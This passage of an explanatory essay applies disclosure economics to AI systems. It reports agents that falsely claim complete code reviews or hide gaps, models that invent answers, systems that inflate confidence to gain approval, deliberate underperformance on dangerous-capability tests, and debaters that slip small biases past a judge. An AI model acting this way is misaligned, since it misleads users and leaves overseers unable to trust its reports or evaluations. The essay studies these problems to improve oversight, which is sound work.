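Agents that left gaps in their coverage missed more of the one to four defects planted in each collection of files. Agents that covered every file missed 32% of the defects, those that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58%, and those that admitted a gap missed 77%, though their users at least knew that the review was partial. Agents missed 50% of the defects across all runs, and 45% when the report admitted no gap.

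These results do not show that the agents were hiding anything. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made no judgment about intent, and an agent may lose track of what it has read, especially when it delegates part of the work to other agents and relies on their summaries. In a separate test of six models, requiring agents to delegate in this way increased the number of complete reviews. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete did not disclose the gap.

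Training may also have taught agents to sound as if they had finished the task. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced false claims by its earlier model o3 to grading that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and reported reducing such claims by rewarding admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

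The five tasks were meant to be long and demanding, so agents may finish a larger share of ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%) from real coding sessions. In a separate collection of 339 such claims that users had challenged and agents had conceded, 69% overstated how well the task had gone. One agent reported that a change would create some missing database tables, and the user discovered that it had not only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors. The 37% does not include reports that were accurate but left out unfinished work, because Yang and colleagues counted only false or unsupported claims.

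## Does the argument hold when the sender is an AI system?

Whether the argument holds depends on what the user asks the AI system. The system can satisfy the premises of unraveling when asked whether a program runs, but fail several of them when asked what it is trying to achieve. This section focuses on the premises about the sender and its evidence, because whether the receiver reasons correctly about silence depends on the user. The argument also assumes that the sender responds to incentives at all, which economists rarely have to defend for sellers and managers.

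### What can an AI system prove?

Much of an AI system's work comes with verifiable evidence, but some of the statements that matter most have none behind them.

| Statement | Evidence the system can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "This theorem is true" | A formal proof that a separate program checks | Whether the formal statement matches the user's question |
| "The code works" | A test run on the user's computer | What the code does in cases the tests skip |
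| "I read every file" | The computer's log of opened files | What the system noticed in them |
| "I found no flaw" | None | Whether it found one and left it out |
| "I have no other goal" | None | Whether it has one |

A record is verifiable only if the system could not have written it. "All 40 tests passed" is an unverifiable claim when the system types it into a report, but it is evidence when the user's own software prints it. That evidence may still be weak if the system also wrote the tests, since it may have chosen easy ones.

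If AI systems cannot prove what their goals are, a user who assumes the worst about them cannot start the unraveling. The user will suspect every system equally, because a system with good goals has no more evidence to show than one with bad goals.

The argument also requires evidence to be easy to show and check. A program can check a formal proof that no human reader could follow. But the log of a long task may take more time to read than the user saved by delegating the task, and a user who never opens the log will respond the same way whether it is damning or clean. Disclosure may also have a downside for the system, such as retraining after it admits a fault, and if the downside is too large, skepticism cannot force the system to disclose.

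### Is the system hiding something, or does it not know?

If an AI system reviews code and does not mention a security hole, it may have hidden the hole or missed it. This is the situation in Dye's model, where the receiver does not know whether the sender has evidence, so the sender can stay silent without the receiver assuming the worst. A log showing that the system opened the right file reduces this doubt but does not remove it, because the system could have opened the file and still missed the hole. How likely it was to notice the hole depends on its ability, which may be what the user was trying to find out.

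Questions about goals raise a deeper problem because an AI system may have tendencies from training that it cannot report, whereas a restaurant owner knows the kitchen's grade. If the system says "I have no other goal," the statement can be false without being a lie, and questioning the system cannot extract evidence it does not have.

Language models also depart from Dye's model because they sometimes answer when they have no evidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told to answer only if it knew. The paper also proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a model that has completed only its first stage of training should invent answers at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appear only once in its training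 data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Users therefore have to judge whether an answer is invented, as well as whether silence means the model has no evidence.

### Does the system want to look strong or weak?

Here, a system "wants" an outcome only in the sense that its behavior tends to bring that outcome about. A seller always wants to look good, but an AI system may gain from looking strong in one setting and weak in another.

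An AI system that must earn permission to act alone has a reason to overstate its confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a system that states its confidence before acting and needs approval if that confidence is too low. Suppose the user approves any action with a stated confidence of at least 90%. The system gains 0.04 from approval and loses the square of the gap between its stated confidence and its true chance of success. A system with a true chance of 70% loses 0.2² = 0.04 by stating 90%, so every system with a true chance between 70% and 90% gains by stating 90%, and the user cannot tell these systems apart. If approval did not depend on the report, the scoring rule would make each of them report honestly. Lovén and colleagues tested five hypotheses in experiments that picked the highest-scoring of several outputs from a language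 model. All five held up, both in the original experiments and in two more model families.

If a high score on a test for dangerous abilities would lead to restrictions, the system has a reason to score low. When users know whether a system has reason to score high or low, they know which score to distrust. When a single test decides both whether a company can sell a system and whether the company must restrict it, users can't tell which score is the worst case, and silence can persist, as it did for owners who might want either a high or a low valuation.

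#### Evidence that works in only one direction

Knowing the system's motive is not enough if the system lacks the right evidence. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, base their theory on the idea that a system can appear less capable than it is by underperforming, but cannot appear more capable. They rank one system at or above another if it can pass every evaluation that the other can pass. Each system can then claim to be any system ranked at or below it.

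Suppose three AI systems can solve 10, 20 and 30 problems. If each system's objective is to look strong, it solves as many as it can, and a skeptical user correctly treats its score as the limit of its ability. If the objective is to look weak, the strongest system can also stop at 10. The skeptical user then can't rule out that a system scoring 10 could solve 30, and the system that can solve only 10 has no way to prove it.

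How little a low score proves depends on how often capable systems hold back. Suppose that half of the systems a laboratory tests can carry out a dangerous task, and that a capable system fails on purpose with probability h. After a failure,

P(capable | failure) = 0.5h / (0.5h + 0.5) = h / (1 + h).

If h is 0, a failure proves that the system is incapable. If h is 0.2, the chance that the system is capable after a failure is 17%. If h is 1, the chance is still 50%, so the laboratory has learned nothing from the test. A success proves capability in all three cases, provided that the system could not have guessed or memorized the answers.

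### Must the system reason about the questioner?

In the usual explanation of unraveling, the sender works out what the receiver will infer from silence. An AI system can learn to disclose without representing what the receiver thinks. Suppose a training program runs the five-type game repeatedly, gives a model a reward equal to the receiver's guess, and sets the guess after silence to the average of recent silent types. At first the model discloses at random, so the guess after silence is 3, and training makes the model disclose high numbers more often and low ones less often. The guess then falls, so training favors disclosing lower numbers too, until the model discloses everything above 1.

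Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, argue that criminal suspects may reach the equilibrium by reasoning or by learning from what happened to others. Lovén and colleagues likewise stress that their result does not depend on how the system reasons. They proved that, for one family of policies, gradient-based training moves a model away from reporting its confidence honestly, even if it starts out doing so. The small bargaining model that became less honest when it was rewarded only for profit is a practical example.

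But a model adapts to the receiver it is trained with. If the guess after silence had stayed at 3 throughout training, types 1 and 2 would have learned to withhold. A user who later announces a skeptical policy changes the incentives, but the model will change its behavior only if it reasons about the announcement or is trained further. The last steps of unraveling are also the slowest to learn, because the reward for taking them is small.

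### When does punishing silence produce lies?

The most serious problem with assuming the worst about an AI system's silence is that a system that answers in ordinary language can often lie instead. In Milgrom's persuasion game, senders cannot lie, so a sender who would lose too much by staying silent has to tell the truth.

Let being believed be worth V to the sender, let a detected lie cost L, and let silence be worth zero. If the receiver detects a lie with probability d, lying pays when

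(1 − d)V − dL > 0, or d < V / (V + L).

With V = 1 and L = 4, lying pays if the receiver detects fewer than 20% of lies. Now suppose that the receiver penalizes silence by S. Lying then beats silence when

d < (V + S) / (V + L).

| Penalty for silence | Lying beats silence if the detection rate is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 100% |

If the receiver detects 30% of lies, the sender stays silent when there is no penalty for silence, but not when the penalty is 1. In the last row, the penalty for silence is the same as for a detected lie, so the sender has reason to lie unless detection is certain.

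Penalizing silence can still produce the truth if the sender loses less by admitting it than by lying. At a detection rate of 30%, the average payoff from lying is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. A penalty of 1 makes silence worse than lying, so the sender will admit the truth if they lose less than 0.5 by doing so, and lie if they lose more.

Detection rates depend on the kind of statement. A user can refute a false "the tests passed" by running the tests. Refuting "I have no other goal" would take independent evidence of the goal, so d may be close to zero, in which case even a very large L would deter little. Slight exaggeration is also harder to catch. Lovén and colleagues found that the number of reports needed to detect inflated confidence grows with the inverse square of the inflation, so halving the inflation roughly quadruples the number needed.

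### Does a right to silence help the innocent?

Courts have the same problem with suspects. Under American law, a jury may not treat a suspect's refusal to answer police questions as evidence of guilt. Jeremy Bentham objected in the 1820s that only the guilty benefit from such a rule, since innocent people want to speak. Seidmann and Stein replied that the rule can also help innocent suspects who do speak. If silence looked like guilt, guilty suspects would tell the same story as innocent ones. Juries would then discount the story, which would hurt innocent people who cannot back it up.

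A right to silence is the opposite of a policy of assuming the worst, because it commits the receiver to conclude nothing from silence, even when the accurate conclusion would be guilt.

In Seidmann and Stein's model, a truthful witness has met the suspect once but confuses the crime with one innocent occasion, and a guilty suspect does not know which occasion. In an illustrative example, it is a party with probability 40%, and a train journey or a visit to a shop with probability 30% each. Of 1,000 suspects, 500 are guilty, and the 500 innocent ones include 50 who met the witness at the party, 225 on the train and 225 in the shop. The jury convicts when it is at least 90% sure of guilt.

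With a right to silence, guilty suspects say nothing, and the jury relies on the witness. If the witness cannot tell the crime from the party, the suspect is one of 500 guilty people or 50 party guests, so the probability of guilt is 91% and the jury convicts. If the witness instead cannot tell the crime from the train or the shop, the probability is 69% and the jury acquits. Silence therefore leads to acquittal 60% of the time, while the best lie, claiming to have been at the party, would fit the witness's report only 40% of the time. Because the guilty stay silent, the jury can believe every story that fits the witness's report, and it convicts no innocent person.

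Without the right to silence, staying silent leads to conviction, so guilty suspects lie. The jury would convict anyone who claimed to have been at the party if all guilty suspects claimed it. If none did, the jury would believe the claim, and a guilty suspect would do best to make it. In equilibrium, 90% of guilty suspects say they were at the party, and the jury convicts a quarter of the people who say so and whose account fits the witness's report.

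| | With a right to silence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects acquitted, of 500 | 300 | 150 |
| Innocent suspects convicted, of 500 | 0 | 5 |

The right to silence saves five innocent people from conviction and frees 150 more guilty ones. A jury that convicts when it is at least 90% sure of guilt in effect treats one wrongful conviction as equal to nine wrongful acquittals, so by the jury's own standard the right does more harm than good. Seidmann and Stein acknowledge that this holds for their basic model. In a variant with serious and minor crimes, the right can do more good than harm, because people who committed minor crimes confess and juries can believe them.

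How much the right to silence helps the innocent also depends on the other evidence. If that evidence is weak, the jury would acquit the innocent anyway, and only the guilty gain. If it is very strong, the guilty would be convicted even if they stayed silent, so the right changes nothing.

#### Do suspects behave this way?

Bibas (2003), in *The Right to Remain Silent Helps Only the Guilty*, objected that 80% to 90% of suspects talk when the police question them, despite the right to silence. Only about 6% of felony defendants go to trial, where the ban on adverse inferences applies. Police can draw those inferences, so silence focuses the investigation on the suspect, while a lie may divert it. The risk of detection also seems low. In one study of 173 interrogations, 79 suspects denied guilt or said nothing incriminating, and the police got none of them to commit to a demonstrably false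 alibi. Most lies are simple denials such as "I didn't do it", which the police cannot refute without proving the crime. By the lying condition, such lies benefit the suspect whether or not silence is safe.

Bibas also argued that the separation of guilty from innocent undermines itself. If jurors trust suspects who talk, they will distrust those who do not, which gives silent suspects a reason to talk. A right to silence works only if jurors can refrain from this skeptical inference, which they may find hard. In one of two experiments covered in PsyPost's *New research uncovers Miranda penalty*, participants judged 58% of suspects who invoked the right and 62% of those who simply sat in silence to be guilty, significantly more than among suspects who talked. The working paper *The Miranda Right to Silence in Criminal Trial* (2005) finds that the right affects how often defendants stay silent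 only if they are completely confident that the court will respect it, and that otherwise the guilty still claim to be innocent.

Others defended the right to silence or found a different reason for it. Seidmann (2005), in *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, developed the formal model and reported that the best data are inconsistent with competing models but not with this one. Leshem (2009), in *The Benefits of a Right to Silence for the Innocent*, dropped the assumption that the truth is always safe to tell. An innocent person may misremember or do badly under cross-examination, and so may prefer silence. In Leshem's model the right protects these people directly, but the jury decides less accurately overall because it has to ignore useful information.

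#### Which kinds of silence should count against an AI system?

The analogy with suspects is imperfect because guilty suspects usually know that they are guilty, whereas a system may not know its own tendencies. Leshem's point applies more easily to AI systems, because a system that truthfully reports doing its best may still face contrary evidence, such as a low score.

Seidmann and Stein argue that the right to silence should cover evidence whose content the suspect can shape, but not physical evidence. It covers a handwriting sample written at the police station, because a guilty suspect can imitate somebody else's hand, but not samples from before the arrest. For an AI system, the equivalent of an old handwriting sample is a log that it could not have altered. If the system withholds such a log, the user can assume the worst without encouraging a lie, since the system has no false log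 to offer instead. But if the user assumes the worst when the system declines to describe its goals, the system has an incentive to describe them falsely.

### What happens when "I don't know" earns nothing?

Tests of language models often unintentionally penalize silence. As Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025, most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that admits uncertainty will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Developers use these scores to choose among models and training methods, so their choices tend to favor guessing.

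The follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy score was slightly lower.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L and abstaining is worth zero. A model that is right with probability q should answer when

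q − (1 − q)L > 0, or q > L / (1 + L).

This is the lying condition with V = 1 and an error in place of a detected lie. With L = 4, guessing raises the expected score if the chance of being wrong is below 20%. With L = 0, as on most tests, guessing always raises it. A guess is not necessarily a lie, since the model may have no better answer to hide, but in both cases the grading rewards an unsupported statement more than silence.

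Kalai and colleagues tested whether models change their behavior when the prompt states the scoring rule. They gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, under rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for an error. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, so a stated incentive can change behavior without further training. But they did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

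As a simple safeguard, the model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Under the stated rules, it improved the scores of all four models at every penalty.

Permission to abstain may not be enough to stop a model from making up answers. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names, in which the models could answer "NA" for any species they did not know. They answered "NA" in 66% of cases and made up a classification in 34%. The share of made-up classifications ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama model. Because "NA" was always correct, the test could not show whether the most cautious models would also refuse questions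 they could answer.

Rewarding "I don't know" has the same drawback as a right to silence, because it also protects a sender that does know. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.75. A model that is 95% sure of its answer has an expected reward of 0.95 from answering, only 0.20 more than from abstaining. If the answer would reveal the model's own mistake and reduce some other reward by more than 0.20, the model gets more total reward by claiming ignorance. If abstaining earned nothing, that reduction would have to exceed 0.95 for claiming ignorance to be the better choice.

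## How can a questioner make withholding unprofitable?

A questioner can announce in advance how it will respond to every possible answer, including silence. When the questioner was unsure whether the sender had evidence, no announced guess after silence did better than the one that follows from Bayes' rule. But an announced rule can also reward senders for showing bad news. In *Evidence Games*, the working paper behind their 2017 article, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) proved that, under fairly broad conditions, no announced rule of any kind helps the questioner.

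### Does it help to fix the rules in advance?

In their example, a dean sets a professor's salary. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Every professor wants the highest salary possible, and the dean wants to pay what the professor is worth. If the dean can't commit in advance to how pay will depend on evidence, professors with good evidence show it and get 90. The others stay silent and get their average value, which is (0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 = 50.

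To bring out the bad evidence, the dean has to pay at least as much for it as for silence. Here are some rules that do this while still paying 90 for good evidence.

| Salary for bad evidence | Salary for silence | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 450 |
| 50 | 40 | 300 |
| 60 | 60 | 225 |
| 50 | 50 | 150 |

Under the best rule, the dean pays these professors 50 in both cases, the same as without any commitment. The dean wants the bad evidence in order to lower their pay, but they would reveal it only if doing so raised their pay.

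The result of Hart and colleagues needs four conditions:

- Every sender wants the highest possible reward, whatever its evidence.
- The evidence is verifiable, and a sender can show all or part of it.
- For any belief about the sender, the receiver has one best reward, and does worse the further it moves from that reward in either direction.
- Senders have a slight preference for telling the whole truth.

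The last condition rules out equilibria in which nobody shows evidence and the receiver would ignore it anyway. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) instead requires that no group of sender types could gain by jointly changing what they show, and reaches the same outcome in almost all such games.

Commitment can help when some senders do not want the highest reward. Suppose that half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and the other half have bad evidence and are worth 30. Those with bad evidence want a salary close to 50, because higher pay brings duties they dislike. Without commitment, nobody shows evidence and everyone gets 45. With commitment, the dean can offer 30 for bad evidence and 70 for silence. Both salaries are equally far from 50, so professors with bad evidence are willing to show it, and the average squared error falls from 225 to 50. But the dean has to pay the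 promised 70 even though only professors worth 60 stay silent.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extended the result to several senders, and to senders who may want to look either good or bad. Their theorem assumes that what one sender knows is unrelated to what the others know, that each sender can show everything it has, and that a sender's types differ only in which direction they want to push the receiver. Suppose a buyer must choose between two suppliers, each with a quality equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Supplier A has evidence of its quality with probability 0.75 and supplier B with probability 0.5. If a supplier is silent, the buyer should guess a quality of 0.33 for A and 0.41 for B, because B is less likely to be hiding something. The buyer's best rule is simple in this case. It should choose B unless A proves a quality above 0.41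 and B does not prove a higher one.

The theorem compares commitment with the receiver's best equilibrium, but players may end up in a worse one. For example, the buyer with a standard of 0.6 may accept proof of only "at least 0.2" and gain nothing. The buyer can prevent this by announcing that it will reject anything weaker than "at least 0.6".

Commitment also seems to help with human senders. Osun and Ozbay tested the theory in the laboratory, in a paper also titled *Evidence Games*, and found that receivers who could commit judged senders more accurately and paid them more. Their explanation is that some people dislike lying enough to show bad evidence even when it lowers their reward. A receiver who can commit can design rewards with these people in mind.

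Hart and colleagues conclude from their theorem that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence. Seidmann and Stein disagree because guilty suspects in their model can lie instead of staying silent. The theorem therefore applies to a system that withholds a log, but not to one that can make any claim about its goals.

### What if the receiver can check only one thing?

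A questioner often lacks the time to check everything a sender says. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the listener should accept depends on two facts that the speaker knows, and the listener can check at most one of them.

Suppose the request is to approve a new program whose speed and reliability are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The program is good enough if the two add up to at least 1. Half of programs meet this standard.

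| Rule | Programs approved | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The listener always checks speed and approves 0.5 or more | 50% | 25% |
| The speaker chooses what to check and the listener approves 0.5 or more | 75% | 25% |
| The speaker chooses what to check and the listener approves 0.67 or more | 56% | 17% |

Letting the speaker choose is useful because the speaker knows where the program is strong. But the listener has to raise the standard to benefit from the choice. A speaker will point to the better of the two values, so the unchecked value must be lower than the checked one. If the checked value is v, the other is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and v, and the program is good enough if it is at least 1 − v. For v of at least 0.5, the probability of this is

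(v − (1 − v)) / v = (2v − 1) / v,

which reaches one half when v is 2/3.

A listener who reasons this way will choose the standard of 2/3 without committing to anything. A naive listener, who thinks the unchecked value could still be anything from 0 to 1, will approve too many programs. According to Hart and colleagues, Glazer and Rubinstein showed that an equilibrium in their setting can always reproduce the best rule.

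If rules alone add so little, a questioner has to change the conditions under which the other party decides what to disclose. The most useful changes restore whichever conditions for unraveling are missing.

### Asking for named items

Unraveling requires the receiver to know that the sender has the evidence. A user who asks an AI system for "anything relevant" does not know this, because the system may have found nothing or judged what it found irrelevant. If the user instead asks for the result of a particular test that they know the system ran, they know it has the result and can treat a missing result as a bad one.

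In the drug company example, the hospital was 60% confident in the drug because the missing trial might never have finished. If a public register shows that the trial did finish, the hospital's confidence falls to 40%, the same as if the company had disclosed the failure. The company therefore gains nothing by withholding it.

Itemized questions also make individual omissions easier to detect. Suppose a system is asked to review 40 files and reports that it found no problems. The user cannot tell whether it checked all 40. If the user instead lists the files and asks for either a finding or "not opened" next to each, a system that skipped a file must say so, leave a blank, or make a specific false statement that the computer's log can refute.

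The list has to come from a source other than the system being questioned, such as the computer's own directory. Itemizing also works only for evidence the questioner can name, because a user who does not suspect that a document exists will not notice if the system omits it.

### Keeping records of what the system saw

Records can raise p, the probability that a sender has evidence, even when the questioner cannot name each item. In the uniform version of Dye's model, raising p from 0.75 to 0.99 lowers the share of informed senders who hide their evidence from 1/3 to 1/11. The receiver's average squared error falls from 0.037 to 0.0028. At p = 0.99, about nine-tenths of the remaining error comes from the few senders who have no evidence, so informing senders then helps more than pressing them.

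Records of every attempt matter as much as records of results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) analyzes a sender who can run extra tests in private and disclose only those that help. Suppose a working program passes an unreliable test 90% of the time and a broken one passes 20% of the time. If the user starts from even odds and knows the agent ran the test only once, a pass raises the probability that the program works to 82%. If the agent could secretly run the test up to five times and report one pass, a broken program would produce at least one pass 67% of the time, so the same report would raise the probability only to 60%.

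A complete log removes the advantage of rerunning the test, because a pass after four failures is strong evidence that the program is broken. A weaker rule, which *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* attributes to a 2023 paper by Lou, requires an agent that shows one result to show all earlier ones too. The agent can still hide a bad run by stopping there and showing nothing, but the user can interpret that silence skeptically.

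### Auditing reports at random

A user who has no time to read every log can audit reports at random. The reporter then risks being caught making a false claim that would otherwise go unchecked.

The chance of detecting a lie is the chance of an audit times the chance that the audit catches it. If detecting 20% of lies is enough to deter them, as in the earlier example, and an audit catches a lie half the time, the user has to audit 40% of reports. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) adds the effort of writing the report to the condition for when lying is worthwhile, so lies that take more effort to write can be deterred with less auditing.

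They also ran an experiment in which one copy of GPT-4.1 proposed trades and another, acting as a risk manager, approved or rejected them. In one condition, the trader added a short explanation and up to four claims that a program could check, such as that the risk was within the limit. In the other, the risk manager saw only the proposed trade. Among trades that were close to the limit but complied with it, the risk manager approved more than 96% of those with claims and at most 9% of those without. When it audited every proposal, it approved none of those without claims.

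The low approval rate does not show that traders were hiding anything, because they had no way to send claims in that condition. The risk manager had instructions to reject unclear proposals without checkable claims, so it rejected trades that were within the rules. A policy of assuming the worst produces this error when senders have no evidence to show.

The experiment is weaker evidence on whether audits deter lies, because fewer than 1% of approved trades broke the rules even when the risk manager audited nothing. In one version, the trader gained 2 from a successful lie and lost 1 from a detected one. Lying should have been profitable on average unless the chance of detection was at least 67%. The risk manager audited only 30% of proposals, yet only 0.4% of approved trades broke the rules. The trader evidently passed up profitable lies, so something other than the audits kept most reports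 accurate.

Bańka and Chudziak also report that checking one random claim worked about as well as checking all four. Bad trades made up 0.6% of approvals with single checks and 1.0% with full audits. But full audits found a fault 26% of the time, while single checks found none, possibly because some faults appear only when an auditor compares two claims. The single checks may have seemed sufficient because there was little for them to prevent.

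### Making admission cheap

Unraveling also requires that the sender lose little by disclosing. An AI system that has failed at a task may have no accepted way to report the failure, or may lose reward for reporting it. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied a simple case of this. A model had to look up a value, such as an account balance, with a software tool that always returned something unusable. The model could report the failure, make up a value, pass off the unusable output as the answer, or invent an excuse such as a privacy policy.

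The main prompt instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to base its answer on what the tool returned. Under this prompt, the model honestly reported the failure every time the tool's response was marked as failed. When the response was marked "ok" but the value was missing or corrupted, dishonest reports were common, reaching 45% when the value had been blacked out. The researchers then compared three changes to the prompt.

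| Instruction to the model | Dishonest reports |
|---|---|
| Base the answer on the tool's result | 14.10% |
| The same, plus check the result | 6.54% |
| Check the result, with no instruction to rely on it | 4.51% |
| The original, plus state whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering | 0.87% |

The required status line also specified when the model should write "FAILED". Of the 688 cases, 92 improved and one got worse. Sethi and colleagues think the line works because it gives the model an alternative to answering. The same instruction helped when they added it to the standard prompts of three widely used agent programs, though dishonest reports remained between 3.6% and 6.1%.

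The status line also makes silence easier to interpret. When the model wrote "FAILED", the rest of its report was honest more than 99% of the time, but when it left the line out, it made up an answer almost half the time. A user can therefore reject any report without the line.

However, the tool failed every time, so the test could not measure how often the status line leads a model to report failure when the tool has worked. A model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. Most of the results also come from one model, and a larger model of the same family did the grading. The task gave the model no reason to hide the failure, so the result shows that a clear way to admit failure helps only under that condition.

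#### Rewarding confessions

Training can go further and reward the admission itself. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a method in which a model answers and then writes a confession, a separate report on whether the answer followed its instructions. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty. Nothing in the confession changes the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating on a test keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.

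Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that the receiver cannot make payments and can reward a sender only through its decision, so the results on commitment do not show that paying for bad news is a mistake, though they may seem to. The dean could reward bad evidence only with a salary that was too high. If the dean could instead pay a separate bonus of 30 for bad evidence, professors who had it would be willing to show it, because they would get 60 by showing it and no more than 60 by staying silent. Every salary could then be correct. The bonus would cost the dean money and might tempt professors to collect rejections. A training reward costs the developer almost nothing, and a model with nothing to confess can earn it by honestly saying so.

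OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehavior. The company reports that the model misbehaved and did not confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those without misbehavior. If the model misbehaved in half of the cases, it confessed to 91% of its misbehavior, but if it misbehaved in only 10%, it confessed to just 56%. The training made confessions only modestly more honest, since the model often confessed without it.

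Confessions reveal misbehavior but do not prevent it, and a model can confess only to what it recognizes as a fault. The method also depends on a grader that can tell an honest confession from a false one, and on the developer keeping the rewards separate. If the developer later uses confessions to decide which behavior to train away, a model that can foresee this has a reason to hide any behavior it is trying to preserve.

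### Adding an opponent

All of these measures still require the questioner to draw the right conclusion from what is missing. Advice can help. Mahmud and colleagues made receiving models harder to mislead by adding a summary of the most successful play from earlier rounds of their game to the models' prompts. The questioner can also avoid having to make the inference by questioning a second party who has the same evidence and the opposite interest.

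Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1986 that hearing from senders with opposed interests can protect even a naive receiver. In the five-type game, suppose two senders both know the number, from 1 to 5, and can prove it. One wants a high guess and the other a low one. A naive receiver guesses 3 after silence. If the number is 4 or 5, the sender who wants a high guess shows it, and if it is 1 or 2, the other sender does. The receiver is therefore always right, without asking why anyone stayed silent. More generally, the protection requires that whenever the receiver would otherwise decide wrongly, at least one informed party prefers the right decision and can prove what the receiver needs to know.

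The second party may not always have evidence. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath and colleagues let a challenger, who wants a low guess, hold evidence with probability q₂, while the original sender holds it with probability q₁. If the type is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and one side's having evidence says nothing about whether the other does, the correct guess after silence is

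√(1 − q₁) / (√(1 − q₁) + √(1 − q₂)).

With no challenger and q₁ = 0.75, the receiver's guess after silence is 1/3, as before, and half of all cases end in silence. If the challenger also has evidence with probability 0.75, the guess rises to 1/2 and only a quarter of cases end in silence. A naive receiver guesses 1/2 anyway, so two equally informed opponents protect such a receiver here, even though neither always has evidence.

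An opponent with equal access to the evidence also improves the sender's decisions. A manager who can hide bad results has a reason to choose a risky project over a better safe one. Ben-Porath and colleagues found that a challenger with better access to the results than the manager makes the manager too cautious, while equal access leads the manager to choose the best project.

Competition without opposed interests or evidence can make matters worse. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Trust me* (2022), sellers could lie about their products. Those with low-quality products tended to lie more when they had a competitor, and buyers did not become suspicious enough to compensate. Both buyers and sellers ended up worse off. Each seller wanted to make a sale, and neither had a reason to establish the truth about both products.

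#### AI debate

AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, applies this idea to questions that a judge cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each earns a reward for persuading the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version with cross-examination. One system sets out a long computation step by step. The other can stop it at any step and dispute the claim, and the judge then checks only that step.

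The judge can check very little, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's model, but here an opponent chooses what to check. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error, while an opponent who knows where it is can point the judge to it.

In the best-known experiments, the debaters had verifiable evidence. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a story that only the debaters could read. A program marked quotations that appeared in the story, so debaters could choose what to quote but could not pass off an invented quotation as verified. Without help, language-model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. After a debate, they were right 76% and 88% of the time.

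Debate could improve a judge's answers because of the evidence the debaters present, not because they oppose each other. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares debate with a single advisor randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Judges did better with debate than with the advisor on every kind of task. They also did better with debate than without help when the debaters had a text the judge could not see, but the results were mixed when debaters and judge had the same information. Debate therefore seems most reliable when the judge's problem is withheld evidence rather than a lack of ability.

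Debate can fail when the two systems share an interest, because the rules give them opposite interests in the verdict but not in everything they might reveal. Two copies of one model may have the same hidden tendency, and neither gains by exposing it unless doing so would win the debate. Holland and colleagues analyze a related gap in a version of debate where the judge has to tolerate small errors, so a debater can bias each claim slightly without losing. These small biases can convey information about a matter that the debate is not supposed to settle, and the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The judge can limit this by checking for a consistent bias across several rounds, but that takes more work.

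An opponent also can't reveal information that neither system has. If both missed the same security hole in a program, neither can point it out, and a judge who expects opponents to expose every flaw may trust the program more than before.

A very long argument can be hard to refute even when the opponent suspects an error. A debater may present a thousand plausible steps, knowing only that the conclusion suits its side. If the opponent is sure that the conclusion is wrong but cannot find the faulty step, it cannot give the judge anything specific to check. The judge cannot distinguish this argument from an honest debater's long and correct one, and so has to accept both or reject both.
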